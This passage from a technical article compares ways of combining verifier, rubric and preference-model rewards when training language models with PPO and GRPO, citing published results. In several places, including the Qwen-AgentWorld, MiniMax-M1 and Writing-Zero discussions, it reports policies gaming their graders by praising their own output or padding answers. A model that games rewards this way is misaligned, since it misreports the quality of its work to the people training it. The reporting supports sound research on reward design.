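The inference is strongest for the first row, because a group of responses with equal rewards gives no training signal, whatever the cause. It is weakest for the last row, because training with a preference reward model might work nearly as well as training with a verifier on some mathematics prompts and teach bad habits on others. The studies of random errors can't show which will happen.

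A builder could test the inference with a small policy and a few thousand prompts that already have suitable graders. One set of runs would send a random 5%, 10% or 20% of prompts to the wrong grader. Another would misroute the same numbers of prompts, all from one type, such as explanations. The wrong assignments must stay the same on every pass, and a trusted grader not used in training should score the policy separately on each type of prompt. If the random mistakes do little harm and the concentrated ones do a lot, the builder should judge the router by its accuracy on its worst type of prompt rather than its average accuracy.

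## Combining rewards of different kinds in one training run

Even when a router sends every prompt to a suitable grader, the graders score on different scales. A rule-based verifier gives 0 or 1, while a preference reward model's scores have no fixed limits and can drift during training. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps when a policy was trained with a reward model alone on mathematics problems with hard-to-verify answers. If a run mixes such scores with zeros and ones, the difference in scale can determine which prompts the policy learns from.

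### Unequal scales under PPO

In PPO, the advantage is roughly the reward minus an estimate from an extra network, the critic. Suppose a batch holds two responses to prompt A (the 17% sum) and two to prompt D (the condolence letter), and the critic has learned the correct average reward for each prompt.

| Prompt | Rewards | Critic's estimate | Advantages | Advantages divided by the batch's standard deviation |
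|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, scored by a verifier | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +0.18 and −0.18 |
| D, scored by a preference reward model | 16 and 8 | 12 | +4 and −4 | +1.40 and −1.40 |

Each letter has eight times as much influence on the policy update as each sum. Many PPO implementations divide all the advantages in a batch by their common standard deviation, here 2.85, but this doesn't change the ratio.

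The larger scale also dominates the critic's training, because the critic minimises squared error. An estimate of 11 for D is only 8% too low but adds 1 to the average squared error. An estimate of 0 for A, which would be correct only if every answer were wrong, adds 0.25. Training therefore improves the estimates for letters first. If the shared network then estimates 1.5 for A, right and wrong answers both get negative advantages.

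The usual remedy is to bring the rewards onto a similar scale. Yin and colleagues, who used PPO, divided their reward-model scores by 20. A fixed divisor works only while the spread of scores stays close to what it was when the developer chose it.

### Equal advantages under GRPO

GRPO removes this imbalance because it rescales the rewards within each group. If a reward model gives four letters 12.0, 12.1, 12.0 and 12.1, the mean is 12.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Four answers to prompt A that score 0, 1, 0 and 1 get the same advantages.

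The rewards in the two groups are not equally informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.1 means people would prefer the higher-scoring letter about 52.5% of the time. GRPO still gives this difference the same weight as the difference between a right sum and a wrong one.

Some developers subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The letters then get advantages of ±0.05 and the sums ±0.5, which reflects the evidence better. But letters that score 16 and 8 would get ±4, which brings back the scale problem seen with PPO.

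Under standard GRPO, the balance between verifier and reward-model prompts depends on how many groups of each kind still produce a signal, which changes as the policy improves. If half of the groups come from a verifier, each group has eight responses, and the policy answers every checkable prompt correctly 90% of the time, then all eight responses are correct in 43% of the verifier's groups. Those groups contribute nothing, while the reward model's groups all still count, so the verifier's share of the useful groups falls from 50% to 36%. At 97% accuracy it falls to 18%, so a run that began as an even mixture can gradually become mostly preference training.

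Developers can counter this by adjusting the mix or order of training prompts. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a scientific model trained on more than 1,000 tasks at once. The tasks differ in difficulty, the model learns them at different speeds, and its developers set the data mixing ratio from measurements of the tasks. Omni-Thinker's developers instead control the order of the tasks.

### Switching between graders

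A pipeline can combine rewards by switching or blending. Switching assigns one grader to each prompt, and the grader can differ between prompts. Blending adds the scores of several graders to get the reward for a single response.

Published recipes commonly switch between reward types depending on the prompt. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes separate rewards for verifiable and non-verifiable prompts, and *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a GRPO-type run that mixes the two and normalises every reward to between 0 and 1. Standard GRPO would cancel this linear rescaling, but the common range matters if a pipeline uses a critic or doesn't divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

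Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, write the switch as a formula in HARMO, their method for training models that answer questions about images:

R_hybrid = R_rule, if the response is verifiable
R_hybrid = R_RM, if the response is open-ended

R_rule is a verifier's score of 0 or 1, and R_RM is a learned reward model's score. In Gulhane and Indurthi's training set of 21,192 questions, 76% come from datasets with verifiable answers. They do not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so would give extra weight to groups with lopsided rewards. The range of the reward model's scores therefore matters in HARMO, as it does in PPO.

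They trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times with each version of the reward. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 39.3 on three benchmarks of visual mathematics. Training with the reward model on every prompt raised this to 42.3, and the switch raised it to 45.1, though that score appears to include a bonus for correct formatting. The switch alone reached 44.4. They also replaced the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a tiny embedding model that measures a response's similarity to a reference. This version reached 43.8, so most of the gain from switching didn't require a large reward model. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by about a point or less in every version that used the 7-billion-parameter model.

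HARMO's final reward adds a format score and a length penalty to R_hybrid, so HARMO isn't a pure switch. The length penalty has a maximum and applies only to wrong responses that are shorter than the shortest right one in the group, so it can discourage hasty wrong answers without ever pushing a right answer below a wrong one. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) has a similar safeguard for a term that rewards short responses. The term ranges from −0.5 to +0.5 but can't exceed 0 for a wrong response. If it were added to a correctness reward of 0 or 1 without this cap, the shortest wrong answer and the longest right one could both score 0.5.

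### Blending several scores

Blending suits responses judged on several qualities, such as prompt B's summary in exactly three bullet points. Under GRPO, the scale of each reward then matters, because the scores are summed before being rescaled within the group. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that the reward that varies most can dominate the advantage, whatever weights the developer chose.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) avoids the worst of this by putting its two scores on a common range. The model learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action, for example what a terminal will print after a command. A rubric judge marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The mean times five gives a score between 5 and 25. Some of the data also comes with a program that gives 0 or 1, and the developers multiply this by 25. They combine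 the scores at 9 to 1:

R = 0.9 · R_rubric + 0.1 · R_rule

Without the rescaling, passing the program's check would add 0.1 to a reward that can vary by 18. The rescaling raises that 0.1 to 2.5. One extra mark on one of the five criteria adds 0.9, so three extra marks add 2.7 and more than make up for a failed check.

This matters because the policy learned to praise its own output, for example by stating that all fields were correctly populated, and the judge's scores rose. The developers describe the rule score as an anchor against this, since self-praise can't change it. By the arithmetic above, its effect is fairly weak. They also had the judge grade predictable content by exact match and gave it only the extracted prediction, without the policy's reasoning.

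The one flaw in the common range is that a response gets a rubric score of 0 if the judge fails to return a valid score, although the worst possible response earns 5. If three responses in a group score 20 and an equally good fourth gets 0 because of this fault, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58.

*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) adds a rule score to a preference reward model's score. The rules are short criteria that one language model extracted from preference data and another checks, so the rule score comes from a rubric judge. The paper rescales the share of criteria met, r, to 10r − 7.5, which matches the magnitude of the reward model's scores. Only the factor of 10 affects GRPO training, because subtracting the group's mean removes the −7.5. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the combined score beat GPT-4 in 21.6% of comparisons on a chat benchmark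 that corrects for length, compared with 15.1% when trained on the reward model alone. The checker credited a criterion only if the response was also concise, which probably helped on this benchmark.

#### Normalising each score first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that summing rewards before rescaling them, as GRPO does, loses information. Suppose a group has two responses and there are two rewards of 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward, GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so the advantages are ±0.71 if the second response earns one reward and ±1.41 if it earns both. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch. In five runs that taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, GDPO finished with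 higher scores than GRPO for both correctness and format.

This fixes the scale problem when rewards are summed, but it gives a noisy score the same spread as a reliable one. A reward model that scores four responses 12.0, 12.1, 12.0 and 12.1 would contribute as much to the total as a verifier that passes two and fails two. A developer can lower the weight of the noisy score, but Liu and colleagues found that when one objective was much easier than another, the policy often optimized the easier one regardless of the weights.

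They had more success when they counted the easy reward only if the harder one reached a threshold. A minimum rubric score for prompt B would work the same way, stopping empty bullets from earning credit.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), on a model for company use, describes a related correction. A verifier scores whether a response follows checkable instructions, and the pipeline penalises the response if its reward model score falls below a threshold for that prompt. The best threshold was the average score of eight responses to the same prompt from a much larger model. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt makes sense because a reward model's scores aren't very comparable across prompts. The threshold also turns an unbounded score into a pass or fail, so the score's scale no longer matters.

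### HERO: ranking right answers above wrong ones

The method in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, called HERO, also uses a verifier and a reward model on the same response, but it never adds their scores. It has four steps:

1. The verifier marks each response in the group right or wrong.
2. A reward model for mathematics scores every response.
3. The pipeline rescales the reward-model scores separately for the right and the wrong responses. Wrong responses end up between −α and α, and right ones between 1 − β and 1 + β.
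4. The pipeline multiplies the rewards by a weight for the prompt, which is higher when the reward model's scores are more spread out.

If s is a response's reward-model score, and the minimum and maximum cover only the responses with the same verdict, step 3 is:

u = (s − min s) / (max s − min s + ε)
reward = −α + 2αu, if the verifier marks the response wrong
reward = (1 − β) + 2βu, if the verifier marks it right

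Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for easily verified problems and to 0.1 for mixed or hard-to-verify ones. When both are 0.05, the best wrong response gets 0.05 and the worst right one gets 0.95. Right responses score above wrong ones as long as α and β add up to less than 1.

The table shows three methods applied to the four answers to prompt A from the previous section, where a fluent wrong answer had the highest reward-model score. GRPO advantages are in brackets, and the GDPO column leaves out the final batch step.

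| Response | Verifier | Reward model | Plain sum | GDPO | HERO, α = β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "399.5" | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 (0.00) | +0.41 | 0.95 (+0.90) |
| 399.5, after two lines of working | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 (+1.01) | +1.59 | 1.05 (+1.09) |
| 395.5, with headings and a tip | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 (+0.61) | +0.29 | 0.05 (−0.90) |
| "400" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 (−1.62) | −2.29 | −0.05 (−1.09) |

The plain sum and GDPO both make the fluent wrong answer more likely, while HERO makes it less likely and still gives a higher reward to the right answer with working than to the bare number.

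#### What happens when every response gets the same verdict

HERO also produces a signal when the verifier accepts or rejects the whole group, where a verifier alone gives none. The reward ranges then no longer limit the reward model's influence. If all four responses are wrong, their rewards lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales them up to full-size advantages. The value of α cancels out, so only the reward model determines the training signal for that group.

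If a pipeline multiplies the rewards by the weight in step 4, as the paper's formula does, and then applies standard GRPO, the same division cancels the weight. Tao and colleagues nevertheless report gains from the weight, from 60.8 to 62.0 on easily verified benchmarks and from 69.4 to 73.2 on HardVerify-Math. Their code may apply the weight to the advantages, since they call the step advantage reweighting, or part of the difference may be chance. Applying the weight after GRPO has normalised the group avoids the cancellation.

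#### Results

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems and compared HERO with plain weighted sums of the verifier and reward model scores. With verifier weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the sums averaged 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 on four easily verified benchmarks, against 62.0 for HERO. On HardVerify-Math they scored 60.2, 61.4 and 60.4, against 73.2 for HERO. The verifier alone scored 58.3 and 61.0, only slightly below the best sum, so adding the reward model's score brought almost no improvement until HERO restricted its use.

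Weng and colleagues summed a rubric score, a global mark and code checks. This sum did much better, and its training curve was the strongest and most stable of those they compared. Their scores all lay between 0 and 1 and measured partly different things, whereas HERO's two graders judge the same mathematics and its reward model is the less precise of the two. *VeriGate* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that scores individual reasoning steps. Adding the verifier's reward to every step at a fixed weight worked less well than using the verifier to determine when the step scores apply.

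Tao and colleagues also compared HERO with two reference-based judges that only mark answers right or wrong. One is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained as a verifier, and the other is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. The table shows the average score on two test sets with hard-to-verify answers.

| Training problems | HERO | Rule-based verifier | Reward model | 1.5-billion judge | 7-billion judge |
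|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 66.3 | 57.1 | 54.6 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| Half easy, half hard | 64.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| Hard to verify | 56.5 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 54.5 |

HERO is ahead in every row, but its lead over the larger judge on mixed problems is too small to rely on. That lead comes entirely from HardVerify-Math, where a 2.6-point gap amounts to six or seven problems out of 250, and the judge did better on the other test set. HERO's lead on easily verified problems is more convincing. With a weaker 8-billion-parameter base model, HERO also had the best average in every row, beating the better of the verifier and the reward model by 2.3 to 3.7 points.

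The smallest gains came from the hard-to-verify problems. The 2026 conference version of *Hybrid Reinforcement* attributes this to the verifier, which rarely accepts answers to these problems, so many groups contain only rejections. How the problems were selected may also contribute. Tao and colleagues generated solutions and labelled a problem hard to verify if its answer failed the verifier, so the set probably includes problems that the solver got wrong.

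The reward model is also least reliable on these problems. When it was the only grader, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, although the average score it gave kept rising. On easily verified problems, accuracy reached about 80% and stayed there. The reward-model figures in the table probably come from checkpoints before the drop.

In the paper's other tests, letting the reward model rank only the wrong responses raised the HardVerify-Math score from 62.2 to 68.4, while ranking only the right ones raised it to 65.2. This is consistent with much of the benefit coming from groups in which every response fails. On easily verified problems, widening the ranges from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the average on the easier benchmarks from 62.0 to 59.4. On mixed problems, a range of 0.1 worked best. A reward model ten times as large made almost no difference.

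#### Prompts that HERO does not suit

HERO assumes that the verifier is reasonably accurate, and Tao and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. If string matching rejects every response to prompt C, on the 2008 financial crisis, HERO trains on the reward model alone and has the same risk of collapse. On prompt B, the verifier can instead have too much influence. If a bullet counter supplies the verdict and α and β are 0.1, five excellent bullets can score at most 0.1 and three empty ones at least 0.9. A strict ranking helps only when the verifier checks what matters most about the response.

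### Seed1.5-VL: separate settings for each kind of prompt

HERO changes how the pipeline calculates the reward for a response. ByteDance's image-and-text model Seed1.5-VL uses switching, and its developers changed the training settings around the two graders instead. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a run based on a variant of PPO, with these choices:

| Setting | General prompts | Verifiable prompts | Reason |
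|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Reward model | Verifier for the task | The task determines which prompts can be checked |
| Batches | Mixed | Mixed | Random shuffling in every epoch |
| Critic | Shared | Shared | Both rewards lie between 0 and 1 |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | 0.00001 | 0 | Limits reward hacking on general prompts and leaves the policy free to explore on verifiable ones |
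| Responses per prompt | 1 | 4 or 8 | Harder prompts need more exploration |

The rewards share a range because of how the reward model is designed. It compares the policy's response with a reference response and estimates which is better, rather than giving an open-ended score. The reference is either a known good answer or the best of several responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. The reward comes from the probability that the reward model assigns, so it can't exceed 1. The developers scale every verifier's result to the same range.

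Putting rewards on the same range doesn't ensure that they influence training equally. If most general responses earn between 0.6 and 0.7, their advantages will be around ±0.05, compared with ±0.5 for a verifiable prompt that the policy gets right half the time. In this case the verifier has more influence. The developers reduce this imbalance when choosing prompts by scoring several responses to each general prompt and discarding the prompt if the best score is too close to the average, as with scores of 12.0 and 12.1.

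The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so it can already roughly estimate response quality. Before the main run, it trains for 100 steps on responses from the starting model. The critic provides the baseline, so one response per general prompt is enough to calculate an advantage. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so a single response would always have an advantage of zero.

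Sampling more responses to verifiable prompts also changes the balance of the run. With equal numbers of verifiable and other prompts, eight responses to each verifiable prompt and one to each of the others, verifiable prompts would supply 89% of the responses. A developer who copies this setting should count responses as well as prompts when choosing the mixture.

The drift penalty differs because a reward model is more likely to give high scores to strange responses unlike those it was trained on, and the penalty discourages such responses. When a verifier accepts a response, the answer is usually right however unusual the reasoning, so there is less reason to penalize drift. This argument is weaker for verifiers that miss some bad responses. A bullet counter accepts empty bullets, for example, so prompts like B might need the penalty even though a program checks them.

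For prompts scored by the reward model, the developers first remove the policy's reasoning from the response, so that the reward model scores only the final answer and the policy can reason in whatever way works. For both kinds of prompt, a response that doesn't separate its reasoning from its solution earns 0.

These are reasons for the settings, not measurements of their effects. The drift penalty and the number of responses per prompt are the easiest settings to vary. A builder could test them by changing one at a time and tracking a trusted score separately for general and verifiable prompts.

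## Do mixed rewards train better models?

Routing is worth its complexity only if a mixture of graders trains a better model than a single learned grader would. In the most direct test, Yin and colleagues kept the training algorithm and the number of prompts fixed and changed only the source of the prompts and what scored the responses.

### A controlled comparison

The experiments used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction tuning. Each run made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts, in 60 rounds of 1,024 responses each. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions with reference answers, or open-ended chat. In some runs, a rule-based verifier scored mathematics and a 1.5-billion-parameter reference-based judge scored the web questions. In others, an 8-billion-parameter preference reward model scored responses to the same prompts without seeing the references.

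The table shows the runs most relevant to routing. MATH-500 and AIME, a harder school competition, test mathematics. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test responses to open-ended requests. In both, a language model compares each response with one from a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval score also corrects for length.

| Prompts | Grader | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
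| None (before training) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Routed: verifier and reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| The same, with another random seed | Reward model for both | 80.6 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 77.0 |
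| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The routed mixture beat the main single-grader run by 2.4 points on MATH-500, or 12 problems. A second single-grader run with a different seed nearly matched the mixture on MATH-500 and scored slightly higher on AIME, so the verifier's advantage in mathematics is no larger than the gap between two runs that differ only in their seed. Its advantage in code is more consistent. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the routed mixture scored 59.6 and both single-grader runs scored 56.6. The verifier was also ahead by 3.5 points when all the prompts were mathematics, and the judge was ahead by 6.1 points when they were all web questions.

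Routing lowered AlpacaEval scores by 6.0 to 7.5 points but made almost no difference on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval drop is hard to interpret because Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20, which may have been too much. This shrinks a 4-point gap between two letters of condolence to 0.2, while a right and a wrong sum still differ by 1, so it could have weakened the influence of the chat prompts regardless of what the verifier did. AlpacaEval is also sensitive to the choice of reward model. When Yin and colleagues trained on chat alone with two smaller reward models from the same family, AlpacaEval scores fell by more than 7 points and Arena-Hard scores rose slightly.

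The number of chat prompts probably matters too. A run on about 3,000 chat prompts alone, with half as many updates, scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval. The routed mixture had 2,500 chat prompts and scored 46.5, which suggests that training on its mathematics half did little to improve conversation.

Replacing the grader matters more on prompts whose answers can differ in quality. A grader that checks only the final answer gives no credit for a clear explanation. On competition mathematics, using the reward model instead of the verifier added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. On web questions, using it instead of the judge added 12.7 points and changed every mathematics score by 1.5 points or less. Some of the web questions are about economics and history, so they are closer than competition problems to prompt C, which is about the 2008 crisis.

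### Why chat training improves mathematics

The policy trained only on chat scored 79.2 on MATH-500, although 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may have learned something about correctness and sound reasoning. The base model may also have been able to solve many of these problems already, and almost any kind of reinforcement learning may have got it to use that ability.

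The speed of the improvement supports the second explanation. After one pass over the prompts (four rounds of updates), the MATH-500 score had risen from 71.6 to 75.6 with the verifier on mathematics and to 77.2 with the reward model on chat. This also fits the experiment described earlier, in which random rewards greatly improved a Qwen model's score. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare throughout. But they counted responses that loop or merely restate the problem as reasoning errors, so part of the drop could be a base model learning to finish its answers.

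Results were similar with other models. When Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the verifier-trained policy led on MATH-500, 82.4 to 81.0, and the chat-trained policy led on AIME, 15.7 to 13.5. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, no run gained more than about 4 points on MATH-500, and only training with the reward model improved conversation scores by more than a few points.

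The models were all small and answered in a single turn of at most 3,072 tokens, without long reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter runs took about three hours each. A policy has little time to learn to exploit a flaw in a reward model in 60 rounds, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a single learned grader would behave in a long run.

### One stage after another

A pipeline can also avoid mixing by using one grader per stage. Yin and colleagues trained with the verifier or judge first and the reward model second, and also tried the reverse order. Each stage had its own 5,000 prompts, so these runs had twice as much training as those in the first table.

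| First stage | Second stage | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, reward model | Mathematics, verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Web questions, judge | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, reward model | Web questions, judge | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

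Training in stages favoured the reward used first. Mathematics scores were higher when training began with the verifier or judge, and AlpacaEval scores were higher when it began with the reward model. Later stages still reversed some earlier gains. The chat-trained policy fell from 61.2 to 52.2 on AlpacaEval after a stage of mathematics, but by less than a point after a stage of web questions.

The best sequence beat the routed mixture on all four benchmarks, but it also trained on more prompts, which could explain the difference. A fair comparison would train both on 10,000 prompts and include a sequence with both stages scored by the reward model alone.

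### One reasoning grader for every domain

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing both the verifier and the preference reward model with a language model that reasons before it scores. It presents this method, RLLM, as a single approach for both checkable and open-ended prompts.

The method has two stages. For mathematics, they sampled 16 responses per problem from the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and had GPT-OSS-120B mark each one right or wrong. They then trained Qwen3-32B to reproduce those verdicts, with a reward of 1 for each match and 0 otherwise. In the second stage, this trained grader supplied the rewards for the policy. There were two versions of the grader, one with access to the reference answer and one without.

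The table gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions after training on 3,000 problems. A problem counts as hard to check if a rule-based verifier can't validate its final answer.

| Grader | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Rule-based verifier | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Preference reward model | 37.3 | 36.0 |
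| Reasoning grader, no reference | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Reasoning grader, with reference | 40.9 | 43.2 |

On hard-to-check problems, the reasoning grader did much better than the verifier, which barely improved the policy. On easily checked problems, the grader's lead was less than 2 points, which is small for an evaluation on five short competitions. Still, good results didn't require a rule-based verifier, even on the prompts that suit it best.

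Aggarwal and colleagues used the same preference reward model as Yin and colleagues, but it did much worse. It produced about half of the verifier's gain on easily checked problems, compared with nearly 90% on MATH-500 in Yin's runs on Qwen3-4B-Base. The starting model may explain the difference. Aggarwal's model, Qwen3-1.7B, had already been through reinforcement learning, so it probably had less unused ability, and further progress depended more on the accuracy of the reward. If so, a preference reward model will look best early in post-training.

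RLLM doesn't fully replace a router. Aggarwal and colleagues trained on mathematics and chat in separate runs with different graders. For chat, an untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B compared the policy's responses in pairs, in both orders, and each response's reward was its average score. With eight responses to a prompt, this takes 56 comparisons instead of eight separate scores. The policy's AlpacaEval score rose from 37.5 to 43.9, against 43.0 with the better of two preference reward models. A pipeline that mixed mathematics and chat prompts would still have to choose between single and pairwise scoring for each prompt, though a wrong choice would probably do less harm than sending prompt C to string matching.

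The grader also has to be much stronger than the policy. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter grader in the same way, the policy scored 37.8, slightly below the 38.8 it reached with the untrained version. The large grader helped most when it was trained on the policy's own responses. With versions trained on another model's responses, the policy scored 41.1 and 40.4, no better than with an untrained, prompted Qwen3-32B (41.9). A builder might therefore have to retrain the grader as the policy changes, and training the 32-billion-parameter grader took 128 GPUs.

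### Mixing tasks or ordering them

A pipeline with several graders can shuffle all the prompts together or present one kind at a time. *OMNI-THINKER* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four tasks. Each task had its own grader: symbolic matching for mathematics, unit tests for code, string matching for general questions, and, for creative writing, GPT-4.1-mini, which compared the policy's response with a stored one. Training used GRPO, so the difference in scale between graders described in the previous section did not arise.

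To choose an order, they trained the model on one task at a time and measured how its accuracy changed on the others. A task can go first if training on the others barely lowers its accuracy, and a task that the model easily forgets should go last. The resulting order was code, mathematics, general questions and then writing.

| Training | Mathematics | General questions | Code | Creative writing |
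|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| Only the task in that column | 56.9 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 78.3 |
| Four separate models, merged | 54.8 | 49.8 | 34.4 | 67.5 |
| All tasks shuffled together | 54.8 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 83.0 |
| One task after another | 60.4 | 52.2 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

Shuffling the tasks left mathematics performance slightly worse than before training, whereas the ordered run improved every task and beat the single-task model in three of the four columns. Both runs used the same data and the same number of passes, so extra training can't explain the ordered run's lead. The choice of order might explain some of it, because Li and colleagues ranked the possible orders using the test benchmarks as well as separate validation data, although the chosen order came second in both rankings.

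They think that entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's next token is, explains part of the effect. Training on mathematics and code lowered entropy on all four tasks, and training on writing raised it. To imitate putting writing first, they trained a model on general questions while sampling its responses at a higher temperature, which makes them more random, and its score on those questions fell from 51.4 to 13.9. Lowering the temperature during writing training raised the writing score from 78.3 to 82.5. These results support putting writing last, but changing the temperature only approximates the effect of training on an earlier task.

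Mixing can hurt even when every prompt has a definite answer. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with numerical answers and on problems whose answers are objects such as matrices or equations. Training on both kinds together gave an average score of 29.9 across their benchmarks, compared with 31.8 from training on the second kind alone. Averaging the weights of two separately trained models gave 33.2. Merging the weights this way worked well there but badly on writing in Omni-Thinker, so it may work best when the tasks are alike.

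### The order in large pipelines

Developers of larger models have also tended to start with checkable tasks. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes training first on mathematics, logic and code with rule-based rewards, then gradually mixing in general tasks scored by a language model. The developers wanted the model to keep training on checkable tasks while it learned the others. Tencent's *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes a similar two-stage run in which reasoning tasks still make up 10% of the second stage's data.

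NVIDIA's developers have tried training with a preference reward model both before and after the other rewards. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), it came first, followed by instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. They reasoned that preference training reduces repetition and verbosity, which leaves more room for reasoning within a length limit, and that general skills should come before specialised ones. They expected little forgetting, because in reinforcement learning the policy trains on its own responses, and old behaviours that still earn rewards keep appearing. They expected more forgetting when two rewards favour opposite behaviours on similar prompts, such as brevity and detailed steps. To reduce that risk, they removed mathematics and competitive programming from the preference stage.

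The successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), puts checkable instruction following first and preference training later. The developers had found that instruction training could damage the qualities people prefer in chat, while later preference training had a negligible effect on instruction following. They state that no order is best for every model. They also changed the supervised data and the reinforcement learning tasks, so comparing the two reports doesn't show which order is better.

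Neither order prevented forgetting entirely. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that some training with verifiable rewards shortened the policy's reasoning and could lower its mathematics scores. The remedy was a stage of distillation, in which the policy learns from saved copies of itself. For each kind of prompt, the developers picked the earlier checkpoint that had scored best on it, and gave every token an advantage:

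aₜ = log p_teacher(token) − log p_policy(token)

Tencent's search agent learns from its subject experts by the same comparison. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a Chinese model trained in several stages, the last of which uses this method to learn from checkpoints of the earlier stages. Because the advantage doesn't depend on comparing responses, the pipeline doesn't need a large group of responses for each prompt.

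Forgetting can also happen within a single stage. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) found that the checkpoints from one GRPO run together solved far more problems than the best single checkpoint. Distilling from those checkpoints after training had levelled off added 2.6 to 7.4 points on search tasks. Anyone comparing a routed mixture with a single grader should therefore save intermediate checkpoints and track scores for each kind of prompt separately, since a final average can hide a skill that the policy gained and then lost.

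### One grader or several

The simplest argument for using one grader is that no prompt can be misrouted. A single reasoning grader can also reward more than the final answer. A verifier gives the same reward to a clear solution of prompt A and to a muddled one that happens to end in 399.5, but a reasoning grader can read the working and give the muddled one a lower score. Scoring web questions with a reward model improved results on AlpacaEval, which shows that rewarding more than the final answer can help.

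Defenders of routing can argue that a router needn't be perfect. With a high threshold, only the clearest prompts go to the verifier, and the rest go to the learned grader that would have scored them without routing. HERO's results in mathematics also show that training can use a verifier and still reward quality.

The case for routing depends partly on grading precision. AIME was the only mathematics benchmark on which the chat-trained 4-billion-parameter policy clearly trailed the verifier-trained one, 11.7 to 14.3. That result reversed with the 8-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence for using a verifier on hard problems. Stronger evidence comes from training with a learned grader that is not good enough. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are mathematical objects, starting from an average of 13.3 across their benchmarks.

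| Grader | Average after training |
|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | 16.3 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 31.8 |

The small judge agreed with human labels on 82.7% of a test set, but training with it left the policy worse than before. On problems with short answers, the same three graders produced averages within 2 points of one another. A weak learned grader therefore does the most damage on prompts that a rule can't check. If it scores the whole training set, it may also mis-score prompts that a rule could have scored reliably.

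A single, stronger grader works when the policy is small, and GPT-OSS-120B improved the policy by far the most. But a developer training its most capable model may have no grader that is much stronger, and RLLM's results suggest that the gap in ability between grader and policy matters. A verifier doesn't have this problem, because a program that compares 399.5 with the reference is as accurate for a large policy as for a small one, provided it can read the answer. The verifier also takes much less compute.

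The other argument for routing is that it resists reward hacking in long runs. *MiniMax-M1* reports that the model's learned grader preferred longer responses. Varying the grader's training data, adding adversarial examples and changing its architecture often failed to keep this bias from appearing in reinforcement learning, so the team had to watch response lengths during training and recalibrate the grader whenever the policy began to pad its answers. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained with preference reward models also learn to append a long explanation of how well the response meets the request, even when it doesn't.

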